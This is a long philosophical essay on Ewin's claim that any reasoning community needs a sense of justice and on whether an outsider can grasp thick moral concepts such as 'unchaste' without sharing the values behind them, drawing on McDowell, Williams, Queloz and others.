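Ewin counts many things as co-operation. People co-operate when they submit a dispute to an arbitrator, toss a coin or talk the matter over. A man who comes home tired and cooks his own dinner instead of taking his neighbour's is co-operating with the neighbour in respecting property. But the restraint has to be mutual, because a man of good will who wandered into the state of nature would be "lucky to last five minutes".

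This is a convincing argument that human beings could not live by force alone, but it explains less about why they restrain themselves. The tired man may leave his neighbour's dinner alone out of fear or habit, or because he likes the neighbour. Ewin holds that co-operation and justice are connected by definition, so anyone willing to co-operate shows a sense of justice. On that definition, a sense of justice may require less moral concern than the phrase suggests. If we reject the definition, we need another reason to think that people who keep the peace must do so because they think it just.

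### Hume's conditions of justice

Ewin draws on David Hume's account of where justice comes from. Hume thought that people need rules of justice because they are selfish and only moderately generous, and because the goods they want are scarce and easily change hands. Ewin does not accept the whole account, but he agrees that moral concepts would be useless to people who were completely generous or not generous at all.

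If people were limitlessly generous, nobody would press a claim against anybody else, so they would have no use for the concepts of a claim or of justice. They would also have no use for kindness as a standard, since nobody would need guiding towards it. Ewin adds that they might starve, because each of them would pass on every gift before using it. If people were wholly selfish, moral concepts would be useless because they could never guide what anyone did.

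Could beings of either kind have other concepts? The generous ones would still fall ill if they ate the wrong mushrooms, so they would need to distinguish food from poison, if only to know what to give one another. Ewin himself uses this kind of need to explain why people have concepts at all. The generous beings could also disagree about the riverbed and settle the matter by giving reasons. So they seem to be a community that reasons without a sense of justice.

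Ewin might reply that their generosity would itself cause clashes. If two friends each insist that the other take the last loaf, they need a way to decide who eats it, and a rule limiting how much each could give away would be a mutual limit. But then they would have a use for justice, which he denies when he discusses Hume. If he stands by that denial, he has described beings who apparently can reason but have no use for justice.

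Ewin gives a reason for taking conflict for granted. Moral concepts have a point only where interests clash, so anyone who asks about moral reasons must already live in a world where they do. This is a fair answer to a human sceptic who asks why he should be just, but it does not help with the generous beings, because they never ask that question.

Wholly selfish human beings would not last long, because human babies need years of care. But Ewin notes that many snakes and sharks look after themselves from birth. An intelligent species of this kind might distinguish prey from poison, remember where the water is, and plan ambushes. It would have no use for justification, but it could have many concepts on the modest definition. Some philosophers argue that a solitary creature cannot get its classifications right or wrong. That would be a reason to deny it concepts, but it does not come from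 Hume's conditions.

### The point of view of a species that has to get on together

In *Kovesi's Moral Point of View*, Ewin later argues that the moral point of view belongs to a species whose members must get on together and have the character to do so. This account closely fits the two conditions above. Limitlessly generous beings would get on without needing rules, so they lack the problem that moral concepts deal with. Wholly selfish beings have the problem but lack the character to solve it.

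Ewin and Tapper give a similar account in their afterword to Kovesi's book. They describe the moral point of view as that of anybody who must share a world with others whose interests and judgements don't always agree with their own. Moral concepts, on this account, contain the standards and prohibitions that people need to get along with each other.

Ewin and Tapper also explain why human beings are in this position. Human infants depend on adults for a long time, and even adults lack the strength, teeth and speed that might have let the earliest humans survive alone. People need emotional ties to their children and friends, and the anger that leads them to defend their group when others wrongly attack it. Even unsociable people depended on others for their upbringing and language.

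This account is about human beings as a species, so it can explain why they have a concept of murder without implying that everyone who uses the concept cares about murder.

It may also include too much. People who share roads need to agree which side to drive on, and "the wrong side of the road" does not look like a moral concept. Ewin can answer that such conventions raise issues of justice once people co-operate over them, so that a driver who ignores the rule wrongs the others. Tapper and Mooney put murder in a narrower group with theft, rape and assault, which they all call kinds of injustice. If we count more of the ordinary rules of shared life as moral, it becomes easier to show that a community needs a moral point of view, but we learn less about its members by showing it.

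### Objections that Ewin considers

Ewin argues that people often act on justice without using the word, as when someone says "I promised" or "I owe it to him". So a society that kept order by taboos and religious precepts, and had no word for justice, would still have a sense of justice if the taboos picked out the acts that social life requires or forbids and people treated the taboos as reasons.

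Ewin's objector can add that a just person must be trying to be just. Suppose I owe an old lady money, forget the debt, and give her the same sum because she is in distress. I have done what justice required, but any virtue I showed was kindness. Ewin answers that people who keep a taboo do so deliberately, because the act is required or forbidden. They aim at justice, though they don't call it that, and they need not be able to say what the requirement is for.

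This is reasonable if the society's members think of the taboo as something they owe to one another. But someone might keep a taboo against killing only because he is afraid of the spirits. If he has a sense of justice, it involves no concern for the people he spares. If he doesn't, a society of people like him might still live in peace and reason together.

Another objection starts from the difference between reasons for joining an enterprise and reasons that arise inside it. If a group of us are building a golf course and my job is to tend the greens, it is unfair of me to neglect them and still claim a share of the benefits. But this gives a passer-by no reason to join us. He needs another reason, such as wanting to play golf. So justice seems to bind only people who already have some other reason to co-operate, which would make that other reason more basic.

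Ewin accepts this about golf clubs but not about co-operation as such. People have to grow up among others before they have any ends to pursue, so they cannot treat co-operation in general as a means to their ends and ask whether it is worthwhile. They find themselves in it, as children find themselves in families. Someone might complain that he has carried such burdens for so little benefit that it would have been better never to have been born. Ewin thinks this man is himself appealing to justice, because his complaint is that others can fairly ask very little more of him.

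A cleverer objector admits that he owes his ability to reason to co-operation, but proposes to drop co-operation now that he can reason. Ewin replies that the objector would have to give up every accepted way of settling clashes peacefully, and with them any security against attack. Because the objector would be fighting everyone else, Ewin thinks the choice is almost the same as suicide.

The objector can answer that bad odds do not make his plan inconceivable. He asks us to imagine a being that never sleeps and could defeat the whole human race. Ewin replies that this being is not a person. It has no human needs, and moral concepts have no place in its world, so the example cannot show that self-interest comes before justice for people like us.

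That may be enough for Ewin's purposes, but it doesn't show that the being lacks concepts or reasons. If snow blocks one pass and the being takes another, it seems to have done so for a reason. Ewin could say that it must have learned to reason among others, but he would then be relying on the being's history and not on anything it needs now.

The hermit is a more realistic case. He learned his concepts in a community and later left. Ewin says that the hermit is still subject to justice, but has put himself in a position where it will in fact require very little of him. For example, he would presumably still owe any money he had borrowed before he left. But he can go on reasoning about the weather and his vegetables for the rest of his life without co-operating with anyone, so although he may have needed co-operation to acquire his concepts, he does not need it to keep them.

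Free-riders, unlike hermits, stay in the community but leave the co-operating to others. Kurt Baier argued that each of us is better off under a system that sometimes overrides self-interest. Ewin objects that this would give me a reason to accept moral reasons only if everyone had to make the same choice. But I could instead trick everyone else into being moral while I look after myself.

Ewin's own reply to the free-rider is that anyone who claims to be reasonable relies on the practice of giving reasons, and that this practice depends on reasons of justice. The free-rider acts for bad reasons, though he does not contradict himself. Ewin admits that this argument may not convince or move the free-rider, and that he may have to be locked up. So someone can reason, and understand an argument about justice, without being moved by justice.

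### How far the argument reaches

Ewin's conclusion is about what people accept "by and large", so it allows individual exceptions. A tax evader drives on roads that exist because other people pay their taxes. This may give him a reason to pay, but it doesn't make him pay or want to. In the same way, the indifferent creature may depend on other people's sense of justice without acquiring one. If Ewin is right, the creature has reasons to be just, but that doesn't settle whether it must recognise them as reasons.

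Ewin hopes his argument applies to more than human beings, and says "reasoning beings" would be a more accurate term for its subject. But several of his premises are about human beings in particular, such as the helplessness of babies and the need to sleep. The premises that might apply to any reasoning creature are that reasons are for explaining and justifying, and that these are activities between people. Even if both are true, he still needs clashes of interest to get from a shared life to justice, and the limitlessly generous beings share a life without them.

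The gap between reasoning and having concepts is even wider. A creature might sort things, consider its sorting, and act on it without ever giving anyone reasons. In their afterword to Kovesi, Ewin and Tapper allow that dogs may have concepts, though nobody supposes that dogs justify their conduct to one another. If dogs do have concepts, having them does not require reasoning in Ewin's sense, and his argument does not show that having concepts requires justice. To extend the argument, he would have to show that only creatures that take part in giving reasons have concepts.

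Ewin's claim that justice overrides everything else is also hard to establish. In the seventh chapter, he says justice gives compelling reasons and the other virtues only good ones. Justice allows me to spend a free spring day reading in a hammock or visiting my lonely aunt, but kindness recommends the visit. If I win money from you at poker, I have a right to it, though it might be cruel to insist on payment when you need the money for your wife's anniversary present. Ewin ranks the virtues this way because he thinks people could live together without kindness, in a cold and unpleasant world, but not without justice.

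It doesn't follow that justice must win whenever the two conflict. People need food more than they need music, but a person isn't always wrong to miss a meal for a concert. Communal life requires people to give justice a good deal of weight most of the time, but it could presumably survive if they now and then let a small injustice pass to prevent great suffering.

Ewin has a way of dealing with such cases. Suppose I have agreed to babysit from half past seven and my house catches fire. He asks whether my agreement ever covered that situation, and treats this as a question about what would justify my being late. If the fire justifies it, I have presumably done the parents no injustice, so nothing has overridden justice. But if we settle every conflict by redescribing what justice required, we make it true by definition that justice always overrides other considerations.

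### Winch on truthfulness

Peter Winch, a philosopher influenced by Wittgenstein, had earlier argued for a similar conclusion from language. MacIntyre (1994), in *Truthfulness, Lies, and Moral Philosophers*, quotes Winch's essay "Nature and Convention", which calls it nonsense to describe truth-telling as a social convention, if that means a human society might not generally adhere to it. Societies can differ about which side of the road to drive on, but not about whether to mostly tell the truth, because people learn what asserting is by learning that an assertion has to be true. Winch compares this norm with what Aristotle called natural justice, which has the same force everywhere whether or not people accept it.

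Liars depend on this norm as much as anyone. MacIntyre points out that even habitual liars tell the truth far more often than they lie, and that a lie works only if other people assume the speaker is being truthful.

Winch's argument has an advantage over Ewin's because it does not depend on conflict. The limitlessly generous beings would have no use for property, but they would still need to trust one another about the riverbed. Winch's argument also starts from language, which might be more widespread among creatures than Ewin's practice of justification. But it is still doubtful whether the norm the argument supports is a moral one.

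MacIntyre gives a good reason for doubt by distinguishing two rules that children learn. They learn to assert only what is true as they learn to speak, and this rule is the same in every language. They learn the rule against lying when somebody catches them in a lie, and this rule varies between cultures. Some people forbid all lies, while others permit or even require lies that protect the sick from bad news or a household from its persecutors. MacIntyre does not conclude that language has nothing to do with ethics. He describes a tradition, including Kant, that treats every lie as an offence against truth and the liar's own rationality. But people who share a language can disagree with that tradition and still understand one another.

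They may also tell the truth for reasons that have little to do with morality. The philosopher David Lewis thought that a population uses a particular language only if it has a convention of truthfulness and trust in that language, and that an interest in communication sustains the convention. The bridge-builders have that interest, and they could tell one another the truth about riverbeds because they want their bridges to stand, without ever thinking that a liar deserves blame.

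Sam Berstler tries to derive a moral reason from Lewis's account by arguing that liars take unfair advantage of the conventions that give sentences their meaning. Haas (2023), in *The Wrong of Lying and The Good of Language*, explains why Berstler needs a principle of fairness. Breaking a convention is not wrong in itself, since nobody does wrong merely by playing cribbage to 131 points instead of the usual 121. Berstler therefore adds that people who benefit from a fair co-operative practice have a reason to accept the restraints that others accept. A principle like this could also extend Ewin's conclusion from most people to each person, because it gives the free-rider a reason to do his share. But that extension assumes a moral principle, and the free-rider could still ignore the reason.

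Haas's main objection is that Berstler's account is circular. Berstler holds that sentences get their meanings partly because people generally assert them only when they believe what the sentences mean. But she also holds that asserting something requires a sentence that already has a meaning, so nobody could have made the first assertion. Berstler could avoid the circle by allowing that people can assert things without relying on what their sentences mean, but then some liars would not be exploiting the conventions of meaning. Haas concludes that the wrong of lying cannot rest on the benefits of language. Her objection counts against using a claim like Winch's, that every society generally tells the truth, to explain why lying is wrong. It does not refute the claim itself, since Winch can make it without saying that truthful assertions gave words their meanings.

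Ewin's account risks a similar circularity. He says that a willingness to co-operate comes before acting on reasons, because it helps to make reasoning possible. But he also describes a person with a sense of justice as someone inclined to accept certain facts as reasons. A creature that cannot yet reason cannot accept anything as a reason, so its willingness to co-operate cannot yet be a sense of justice. Ewin comes close to admitting this in his seventh chapter, where he says that a willingness to meet proper claims does not explain how co-operation began, and that people also needed warmer feelings and a readiness to approach one another. If those feelings came first, reasoning grew out of sociability, and a sense of justice may have developed alongside reasoning instead of underlying it.

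## Whether a moral concept can be understood without sharing its outlook

Even if Ewin had shown that no community can reason without a sense of justice, a single person might still understand a community's moral concepts without caring about what they protect. Suppose an anthropologist spends two years in a village where people take chastity very seriously. At first she thinks "unchaste" means showing too much skin or being alone with a man. But nobody minds when women wash clothes in the river with bare arms, while bare arms at the market cause a scandal. A nurse may bathe a sick man behind a closed door, but a widow who laughs too long at the miller's jokes is considered unchaste. By her second year the anthropologist applies the word as well as the villagers do. When the first telephones arrive and an engaged couple start talking late at night, each alone in a separate house, she knows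 before anyone speaks that the aunts will call it unchaste. She also thinks chastity is a bad ideal that restricts women's lives, and she doesn't intend to live by it.

Thick concepts, such as chaste and cruel, describe and evaluate at once. Thin concepts, such as good and wrong, describe much less. If we hear that somebody did something cruel, we can guess that somebody suffered and that the speaker condemns the act, but if we hear only that he did something wrong, we know almost nothing about what happened. Bernard Williams, who introduced the terms "thick" and "thin" in 1985, held that people apply thick concepts according to what the world is like, and that these concepts also guide what people do. Suppose an anthropologist is studying villagers who call some people "unchaste". She could learn the word as she learns the local names of birds if the villagers applied it purely on the basis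 of how people behave. But if their disapproval also helps to settle what counts as unchaste, she may need to share some of that disapproval, or at least understand it.

### McDowell's outsider

John McDowell's "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981) is the usual starting point for this dispute. In it, McDowell argues against non-cognitivists such as Hare, who hold that moral judgements mainly express attitudes. According to McDowell, they have to divide the use of a word like "cruel" into two parts. The speaker notices a feature that exists regardless of what anyone values, and then takes an attitude towards it. If this division were always possible, an outsider could learn to spot the feature and predict what a community would call cruel next without even trying to understand why its members mind, which McDowell finds hard to believe.

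McDowell's outsider lacks an understanding of what a community admires. McDowell says in passing that someone might well predict the community's judgements without sharing its admiration for the virtue in question. So the anthropologist is not a counterexample, because she has spent two years making sense of what the villagers admire. The outsider is more like a colleague who never asks why the villagers care and works only from recordings of who stood where, for how long and in what clothes.

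Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, complains that philosophers invoke the argument far more often than they state it. He reconstructs it in four steps:

1. People who use at least some moral words are really applying concepts, and not just letting off steam.
2. If non-cognitivism is true, people really apply a concept only when they pick out a natural kind of thing, which exists whatever anybody values.
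3. If a concept picks out a natural kind, an outsider who ignores the community's values could in principle learn which things it covers.
4. For at least one of the moral concepts that people really apply, no such outsider could learn this.

It follows that non-cognitivism is false. Non-cognitivists can resist this conclusion in several ways. Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard, for example, deny that people need a natural kind to apply a concept properly. For Blackburn, it is enough that we worry when we react differently to two cases and cannot find a difference between them. But we can set non-cognitivism aside when asking what a creature needs to have a moral concept, and concentrate on the claim about the outsider.

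Hare rejected that claim. He imagined a hard-bitten person who can recognise the qualities that others call kind but does not esteem them. If this person meets someone with slightly different qualities, he can still predict that others will call her kind. Blomberg thinks Hare misses the point by assuming that the old and new qualities resemble each other in a way that is visible without any interest in kindness, which is exactly what McDowell denies. But McDowell offers little beyond an appeal to intuition. Blomberg puts the burden of proof on Hare, since Hare has to find a neutral description inside every thick concept, while McDowell needs only one concept that lacks it.

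Hare's reply suggests another way for the outsider to succeed. The colleague with the recordings could watch the aunts instead of the engaged couple. With practice, he might predict their verdicts from their faces and past quarrels, but he could not tell when they were mistaken. Suppose they call the widow unchaste only because she owes them money. The anthropologist can see that the widow has done nothing wrong by the village's own ideal, while the colleague can say only that the aunts have condemned her. This difference matters more in deciding who has the concept than the number of correct predictions.

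### Shapelessness

McDowell suggests that the outsider would fail because no neutral feature or pattern unites all the cruel acts and excludes the rest. Philosophers call a concept of this kind shapeless. McDowell points out that a concept can be shapeless even if, as most philosophers accept, two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other respect. Each cruel act may be cruel because of its neutral features without sharing those features with every other cruel act. Inventing a neutral word for the cruel acts would not help, since people might be able to learn the new word only by way of the old one.

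If cruelty is shapeless, cruel acts have nothing in common except that they are cruel. Variety among cruel acts is not enough to show this. A jellyfish and a horse are made very differently, but both are animals, and calling something an animal does not evaluate it.

Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, argues that philosophers who think a thick concept cannot be broken down into a description and a thin evaluation must say that such concepts are shapeless. This commits them to holism and particularism. Holism is the view that a feature which makes one act tactful may make no difference to another, or may even make it tactless. Particularism is the view that there are no true and useful principles about what an act must be like to be tactful. Roberts's examples make both views fairly plausible. It can be tactful to slip out of a conversation unnoticed, or to stay and draw attention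 to oneself. Interrupting someone who is about to blunder may be impolite yet tactful.

Some of the other commitments are harder to accept. Two acts might share all their own neutral features, yet only one might be tactful because their surroundings differ. Roberts thinks we could guarantee the same verdict on both only by requiring the whole world around them to be the same.

Shapelessness alone does not establish the view, because someone could accept it and still analyse tact as a rough description plus a kind of goodness that follows no rule. To rule out this analysis, defenders of the view have to say that calling an act tactful is an evaluation in its own right, not a way of calling it good. A tactful act could then be good, bad or neither, depending on the case. Roberts admits that this conflicts with the common belief that tact and courage are always good to some extent. She also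 thinks defenders have to explain what makes a concept evaluative.

If chastity has a neutral shape, meaning that its cases share a pattern that can be described in neutral terms, the anthropologist could in principle write down a rule that a successor with no interest in the villagers' ideals could apply immediately. If chastity is shapeless, she could not write such a rule, however long, and her successor could use her list of cases only by working out what the villagers saw in them, as she did.

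If she found no rule in two years, we still would not know which of these is true, because a rule might exist but be very complicated. Roberts concedes that there is no conclusive argument for shapelessness, or against it. Even if chastity is shapeless, an outsider may still be able to learn the concept. Jonathan Dancy, a well-known defender of particularism, has drawn on theories of how people learn by example to argue that a moral agent could learn a shapeless concept. He was thinking of people who already have moral concerns. But if people can learn a concept from enough examples without a rule, it is not obvious that a learner without those concerns must fail.

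### Description plus evaluation

Separatists hold that a thick concept consists of a description and an evaluation that we can tell apart. In the simplest version, roughly Hare's, an act is courageous if it has certain neutral features and is good because it has them. The neutral features alone determine which acts the word covers. Kovesi, who denied that anyone describes things from a purely descriptive point of view, would have rejected both the separatists' account and their vocabulary.

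The view that a concept like courage combines a neutral description with an evaluation is hard to defend. In *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*, Croom takes the neutral part of courage to be "strength and determination in the face of conflict". He then imagines a man who wants to read in peace in a hospital full of crying babies and, with great determination, slaps each of them to quiet them. The man fits the description but isn't courageous. We could add that the determination must be appropriate, but that would put an evaluation into the description, which Croom thinks non-cognitivists cannot allow.

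But several philosophers have allowed that someone can understand a moral concept without sharing its outlook. Blackburn imagines people who say "fat" with a sneer. They may not say it of Luciano Pavarotti, because they admire him too much in other ways. Their attitude then helps determine whom they call fat in that tone, although the word and the sneer remain separate. Blackburn accepts that an outsider might never master some concepts, such as funny and gross. By Blomberg's account, however, he thinks that cruel and courageous have a neutral shape, which would make them easier for an outsider to learn.

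Elstein and Hurka (2009), in *From thick to thin*, give more detailed analyses, including one of cruelty that answers Hilary Putnam, who thought that separatists could not explain it. Putnam considered "causes deep suffering" as the neutral part of "cruel" and gave two counterexamples. Before anaesthetics, surgeons caused terrible pain but were not normally cruel. And a person who debauches a gifted youngster, so that she never fulfils her talent, may be extremely cruel without causing any obvious pain.

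Elstein and Hurka deal with the surgeons by adding a motive. Cruel people cause pain because they want it for its own sake or are indifferent to it, and neither was true of the surgeons. To include the ruined talent, they replace "pain" with "something bad". If we complete the analysis on the model they give for courage, it is roughly that an act is cruel if it is bad and involves causing something bad for another person, out of desire for it or indifference to it, where any act that does this is bad for that reason.

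The word "bad" condemns the cruel act at the beginning, but in the middle it helps determine which acts are cruel. We can't tell whether the person who ruined the youngster's talent was cruel until we decide whether a wasted talent is bad. Somebody who thinks that only pain is bad will answer differently from Putnam.

McDowell's argument about the outsider does not refute this analysis. A person who ignores what a community counts as bad cannot predict what it calls cruel, as McDowell claimed, but the concept still breaks down into a description and the thin concept of badness. If badness is shapeless, cruelty will be shapeless for the same reason, so shapelessness alone does not refute the analysis either.

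A critic could reply that we sometimes need the thick concept to make the thin judgement. For instance, perhaps we can't tell whether a goal is good in the way that matters to integrity without first deciding whether sticking to it would show integrity. Elstein and Hurka find this implausible. The Spartans at Thermopylae were courageous because Greece was worth defending, and for the same reason they would have shown integrity by refusing a bribe to leave. It would be odd to know that a cause was worth dying for and still wonder whether it was worth sticking to.

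Elstein and Hurka have a good answer to McDowell about the structure of thick concepts, but in giving it they agree that nobody can reliably apply "cruel" without some grasp of what is bad, or of what other people think is bad. They differ from defenders of shapelessness over how firm this requirement is. They hold that the things a thick concept applies to always share some property that nothing else has, even though the word's meaning does not specify it. Roberts observes that an outsider who found this property could sort every case correctly while ignoring the values, although he would be very unlikely to find it.

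Their analysis of "lewd", adapted from Gibbard's, is closer to the anthropologist's case. A lewd act is wrong because it somehow goes beyond the limits on sexual display. This rules out calling a wife-beater lewd merely because he beats his wife, but it does not settle what the limits are. If "unchaste" works similarly, the anthropologist has to know which limits the villagers believe in.

Elstein and Hurka distinguish what people intend a word to cover, which depends on their values, from what it actually covers, which depends on which values are correct. If the anthropologist is right that there is nothing wrong with breaking the villagers' limits, then the late-night telephone calls, and anything else that is wrong only by those limits, are not unchaste. So, awkwardly, she has learned to apply the villagers' word perfectly to things it does not cover, much as a historian might learn whom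 people in the seventeenth century would have called a witch.

### Evaluation outside the meaning

The consequence is easier to avoid if disapproval is not part of what "unchaste" means. Väyrynen defends a view of this kind in *Thick Concepts and Underdetermination*. People who call something rude usually convey disapproval, but a sentence can convey more than its words mean. On such a view, the anthropologist could agree that the engaged couple were unchaste and object only to the disapproval the aunts convey by saying so.

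Väyrynen criticizes an argument that the meaning of a thick concept includes an evaluation. "Selfish" means something like putting one's own interests before the greater interests of others, but this description does not specify how much greater the others' interests must be. Most people would not call it selfish to spend £100 on shoes instead of giving the money to famine relief. Since the description leaves this threshold open, some philosophers infer that an evaluation must set it.

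Väyrynen replies that many ordinary words leave the same sort of gap. A woman may count as tall among ballerinas but not among basketball players because the context supplies the standard, and nobody concludes that "tall" contains praise or blame. "Generous" works similarly, since we expect more from a millionaire than from a pauper. The gap would therefore exist whether or not thick words had evaluations in their meanings.

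He also recalls Thrasymachus, the character in Plato's *Republic* who despises justice. Thrasymachus seems to be disagreeing with people who praise justice, not just changing the subject. If so, someone can use the concept without thinking just arrangements good.

These points weaken one argument for treating evaluation as part of a word's meaning, but they do not show that it isn't part of the meaning. They also concern only evaluations of the things a word applies to. Väyrynen does not deny that "courageous" might contain an evaluation of the goal for which somebody takes a risk. He also lists speakers' interests in comparing and classifying things among the factors that can set a standard. So even if the indifferent creature knew what "generous" meant, it would still have to notice what the people around it were interested in.

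### Millgram's charge

Millgram (1995), in *Thick Ethical Concepts and the Fact-Value Distinction*, argues that nobody has ever made the argument from thick concepts, which philosophers typically invoke to show that facts and values are inseparable. Millgram thinks they are right to doubt the distinction, but that the mere use of thick concepts gives them no reason to.

Millgram borrows a device from Hare, who noticed that we can use tone of voice or quotation marks to cancel the praise or blame in a thick word. Millgram marks the cancelled version with a star. In the village, chaste\* would cover whatever chaste covers but recommend nothing. Someone might be able to understand chaste\* without first understanding chaste, because a concept formed from another can sometimes be learned without it. Programmers formed the concept of debugging from that of a bug, but a novice can learn to debug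 a program without thinking about insects. The concept of a hat-rack is different, because it is hard to see how anyone could grasp it without knowing what a hat is. Millgram admits that his starred concepts look fishy, but he complains that philosophers have assumed, when they needed to prove, that these concepts depend on the originals as the concept of a hat-rack depends on that of a hat.

He also asks what sharing an outlook is supposed to contribute. It might only supply motivation, as few people would bother to master the jargon of stamp-collecting unless they liked stamps. Or it might help determine what the concept covers, as "delicious" covers only food that the speaker likes. But we can easily separate the condition that something is food from the condition that the speaker likes it. Neither possibility would make fact and value inseparable.

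Millgram's best example is that nobody without a liver could discover any facts, yet this does not blur the distinction between facts and livers. Likewise, even if only people with certain values could recognise cruelty, cruelty might still be a plain fact. This is a good objection to anyone who uses thick concepts to attack the distinction between fact and value. But we are asking what a creature needs in order to have a concept, so it matters here whether it needs a liver or certain values.

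Millgram finds a more ambitious argument in McDowell's "Virtue and Reason" (1979). McDowell treats a virtue as a sensitivity that leads only to right conduct, and he argues that no set of rules could reproduce it. Millgram points out that having an ordinary thick concept does not require so much. A judge who sees that someone is the winner has a reason to award her the prize, but he may decide not to if the mafia has chosen somebody else. If nobody could have the concept of kindness without always acting rightly, we would have no reason to believe that anyone has it. Under such a requirement, the anthropologist would lack the concept of chastity, but so would the aunts.

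### Williams's observer

Williams agreed with McDowell that a neutral equivalent for a thick concept may not be available, but he thought that an insightful observer, such as an anthropologist, can still understand and anticipate the concept's use without sharing its users' values. But the observer, in words that Blomberg quotes, "also has to grasp imaginatively its evaluative point". Williams called this position the ethnographic stance. He said the idea that one must share a concept's interest to pick it up came from a seminar that Philippa Foot and Iris Murdoch held in the 1950s. His requirement for the observer is a deliberately weaker version of that idea.

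Williams compared the observer with someone who knows a school's slang but is in no position to use it. The observer can recognise that what the locals say is true without saying it himself. Millgram finds the comparison unhelpful, since a teacher can know his own nickname without realising that it is derogatory. The anthropologist understands much more than this teacher. If she knew only which acts the aunts call unchaste, and not that they think less of people for them, she would hardly understand the word.

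Blomberg raises a deeper difficulty. He says defenders of the position have not explained how grasping an evaluative point differs from accepting it, if grasping the point is not just finding a neutral description. Without an explanation, Hare can suspect them of requiring the observer to share the values after all.

If the anthropologist had only a neutral description of unchaste behavior, drawn from the cases she had seen, she probably wouldn't know how to judge phone calls when the telephones arrived, since the callers aren't touching or even in the same room. If she accepted the ideal of chastity, she would treat the fact that a call was unchaste as a reason not to make it. In fact she judges the new case correctly and still telephones whomever she likes. Neither Hare's description nor the aunts' conviction would explain this, though it remains unclear what goes on in her mind when she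 does it.

### Engaged and disengaged use

The philosopher A. W. Moore describes this contrast as one between engaged and disengaged use of a concept, and gives the Jewish concept of Shabbat as an example. Someone who is not Jewish can understand what Shabbat is and the part it plays in the lives of those who observe it. She can use the concept to explain why her neighbours won't answer the phone on a Saturday. But she does not arrange her own week around it, as an engaged user would.

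Queloz (2025), in *The Ethics of Conceptualization*, develops the distinction by arguing that disengaged users need sympathy but not identification. By sympathy he means what David Hume meant, the capacity to feel one's way into other people's sentiments, and he compares it to the unplucked strings on a sitar that vibrate along with the others. Engaged users also identify with the outlook, so they act on the reasons it gives them and feel the emotions that go with it. Queloz quotes the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who says observers can fail by writing about witchcraft either as a witch would or as a geometer would, and the colleague with the recordings fails in the second way.

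A person can stop acting on a moral concept and still feel the emotions that go with it. Queloz mentions someone who no longer treats chastity as a reason for anything but still feels pangs of guilt about it. Suppose one of the village girls moves to the city, decides that her aunts were wrong, and moves in with her boyfriend. If she still feels a twinge whenever she telephones him at night, she has not fully disengaged from the concept. She began as an engaged user and is gradually moving toward the disengaged use that the anthropologist learned, having started without the concept and never felt guilty about such things.

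Both of them understand the word, so a person can use a concept without being an engaged user of it at the time. The anthropologist's case also shows that someone can acquire a moral concept without ever having lived by it. Queloz does not try to settle what concepts are, but he assumes that having one goes along with abilities to recognise, classify and infer. By that standard, the anthropologist has the concept of chastity, because she can pick out unchaste acts and knows what the villagers infer from them.

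Queloz warns disengaged users against misreporting what the villagers think. The anthropologist knows that the villagers see certain reasons only because they have the concept of chastity, so she might wrongly report them as thinking "by our customs, she has a reason not to telephone him". The aunts think that the girl has a reason not to telephone him, and that the anthropologist has the same reason, whether or not she has ever heard of chastity. Somebody who took the villagers' ideal for a local rule of etiquette would misunderstand it, even if she always applied the word correctly.

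### Concepts and concerns

Queloz uses the distinction to ask which concepts deserve people's confidence. He says we should judge a concept by whether it serves its users' concerns. These include needs, desires, loyalties, projects and unselfish ideals, such as wanting other people to be free. If someone still identifies with a concern after learning where it came from and thinking critically about it, she has some reason to use a concept that serves it. Queloz leaves it to each person to decide which concerns are really hers.

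He defends this answer using a dispute between Williams and the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Dworkin proposed to define liberty so that it would no longer conflict with equality. Williams objected that people had a use for the concept of liberty because they cared about a more basic kind of freedom, and that they would go on caring about it however liberty was defined. He thought Dworkin's definition would only make it harder for them to see what they were losing.

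This is close to Kovesi's view that people form concepts to meet needs, but Queloz pays more attention to whose needs they are. A concept may serve one group at the expense of another, which is one of the things people mean when they call it ideological. Suppose the village has its ideal of chastity because the men want to be sure which children are theirs. The aunts may know nothing about this and gain nothing from it, yet still feel strongly about the widow. They care about chastity without having the concern that explains why the concept exists. The anthropologist may understand the men's concern better than anyone in the village, and that may be why she rejects the ideal.

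Kovesi's theory already allowed that people can understand the need behind a concept without having that need themselves. The example of the anthropologist is good evidence that this is possible with a moral concept, even in cases as strange as the telephone calls.

### A visitor with no such concerns

The anthropologist does have other concerns of a similar kind. She has felt ashamed, she minds when people break their word, and she once ended a friendship over a betrayed confidence. She can start from these experiences when she tries to imagine what the aunts feel about the widow. Queloz makes the related point that people who examine their own concepts can step back from one concept or a connected group, but not from all of them at once, because they need some concepts to think with.

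Queloz's comparison with the sitar suggests that a visitor could not do as well if he had never been ashamed, resented anything, or cared whether anyone was treated well or badly. The sitar's extra strings vibrate only because they are tuned to notes that the player is likely to sound, and this visitor has no feelings or concerns that could respond to the outlook in a similar way. If understanding an outlook means resonating with it, he would be in much the same position as the colleague with the recordings, however carefully he listened.

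But resonance may not be the only way to understand a concern. The visitor presumably wants some things and fears others. He could learn that the villagers avoid unchaste conduct roughly as he avoids pain, that they also want others to avoid it, and that they think less of those who don't. From this he might work out what they would say about the telephones. He might even notice that the aunts were being unfair to the widow, if he understood that the villagers do not count a debt as a reason to call someone unchaste. Reasoning this way would be slower than imagining their feelings, and it might fail in cases the anthropologist finds easy.

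Neither McDowell nor Williams rules this out. McDowell's outsider does not try to make sense of the villagers' admiration, whereas this visitor tries as hard as he can. Williams requires an imaginative grasp of the concept's point but does not say what the imagination needs to draw on. Psychopaths may be real examples of such a visitor, if they lack moral concern as completely as some researchers believe. We cannot infer from the anthropologist's success how such a visitor would do, because she has cared all her life about how people treat one another.

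## Being aware and being morally aware

A visitor who had never cared how people treat one another could presumably still notice when someone was tired or in pain. It is less clear whether he could see this as morally important. Lawrence Blum (1994) gives an everyday example in *Moral Perception and Particularity*. John and Joan are sitting on a subway train while some other passengers stand, including a woman in her thirties with two fairly full shopping bags. John is aware of the woman but isn't paying her much attention, whereas Joan is distinctly aware that she is uncomfortable.

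Blum thinks this is a moral difference between them even before either of them does anything. John may have admirable principles and apply them impartially, but a principle about helping people is no use if he doesn't notice that anyone needs help.

Now suppose a pickpocket by the door noticed the woman's discomfort before Joan did, because someone who keeps shifting heavy bags between her hands is unlikely to feel him reach into her coat. John, Joan and the pickpocket all perceive the scene, but only Joan and the pickpocket notice the discomfort, and only Joan takes it as a reason to help the woman.

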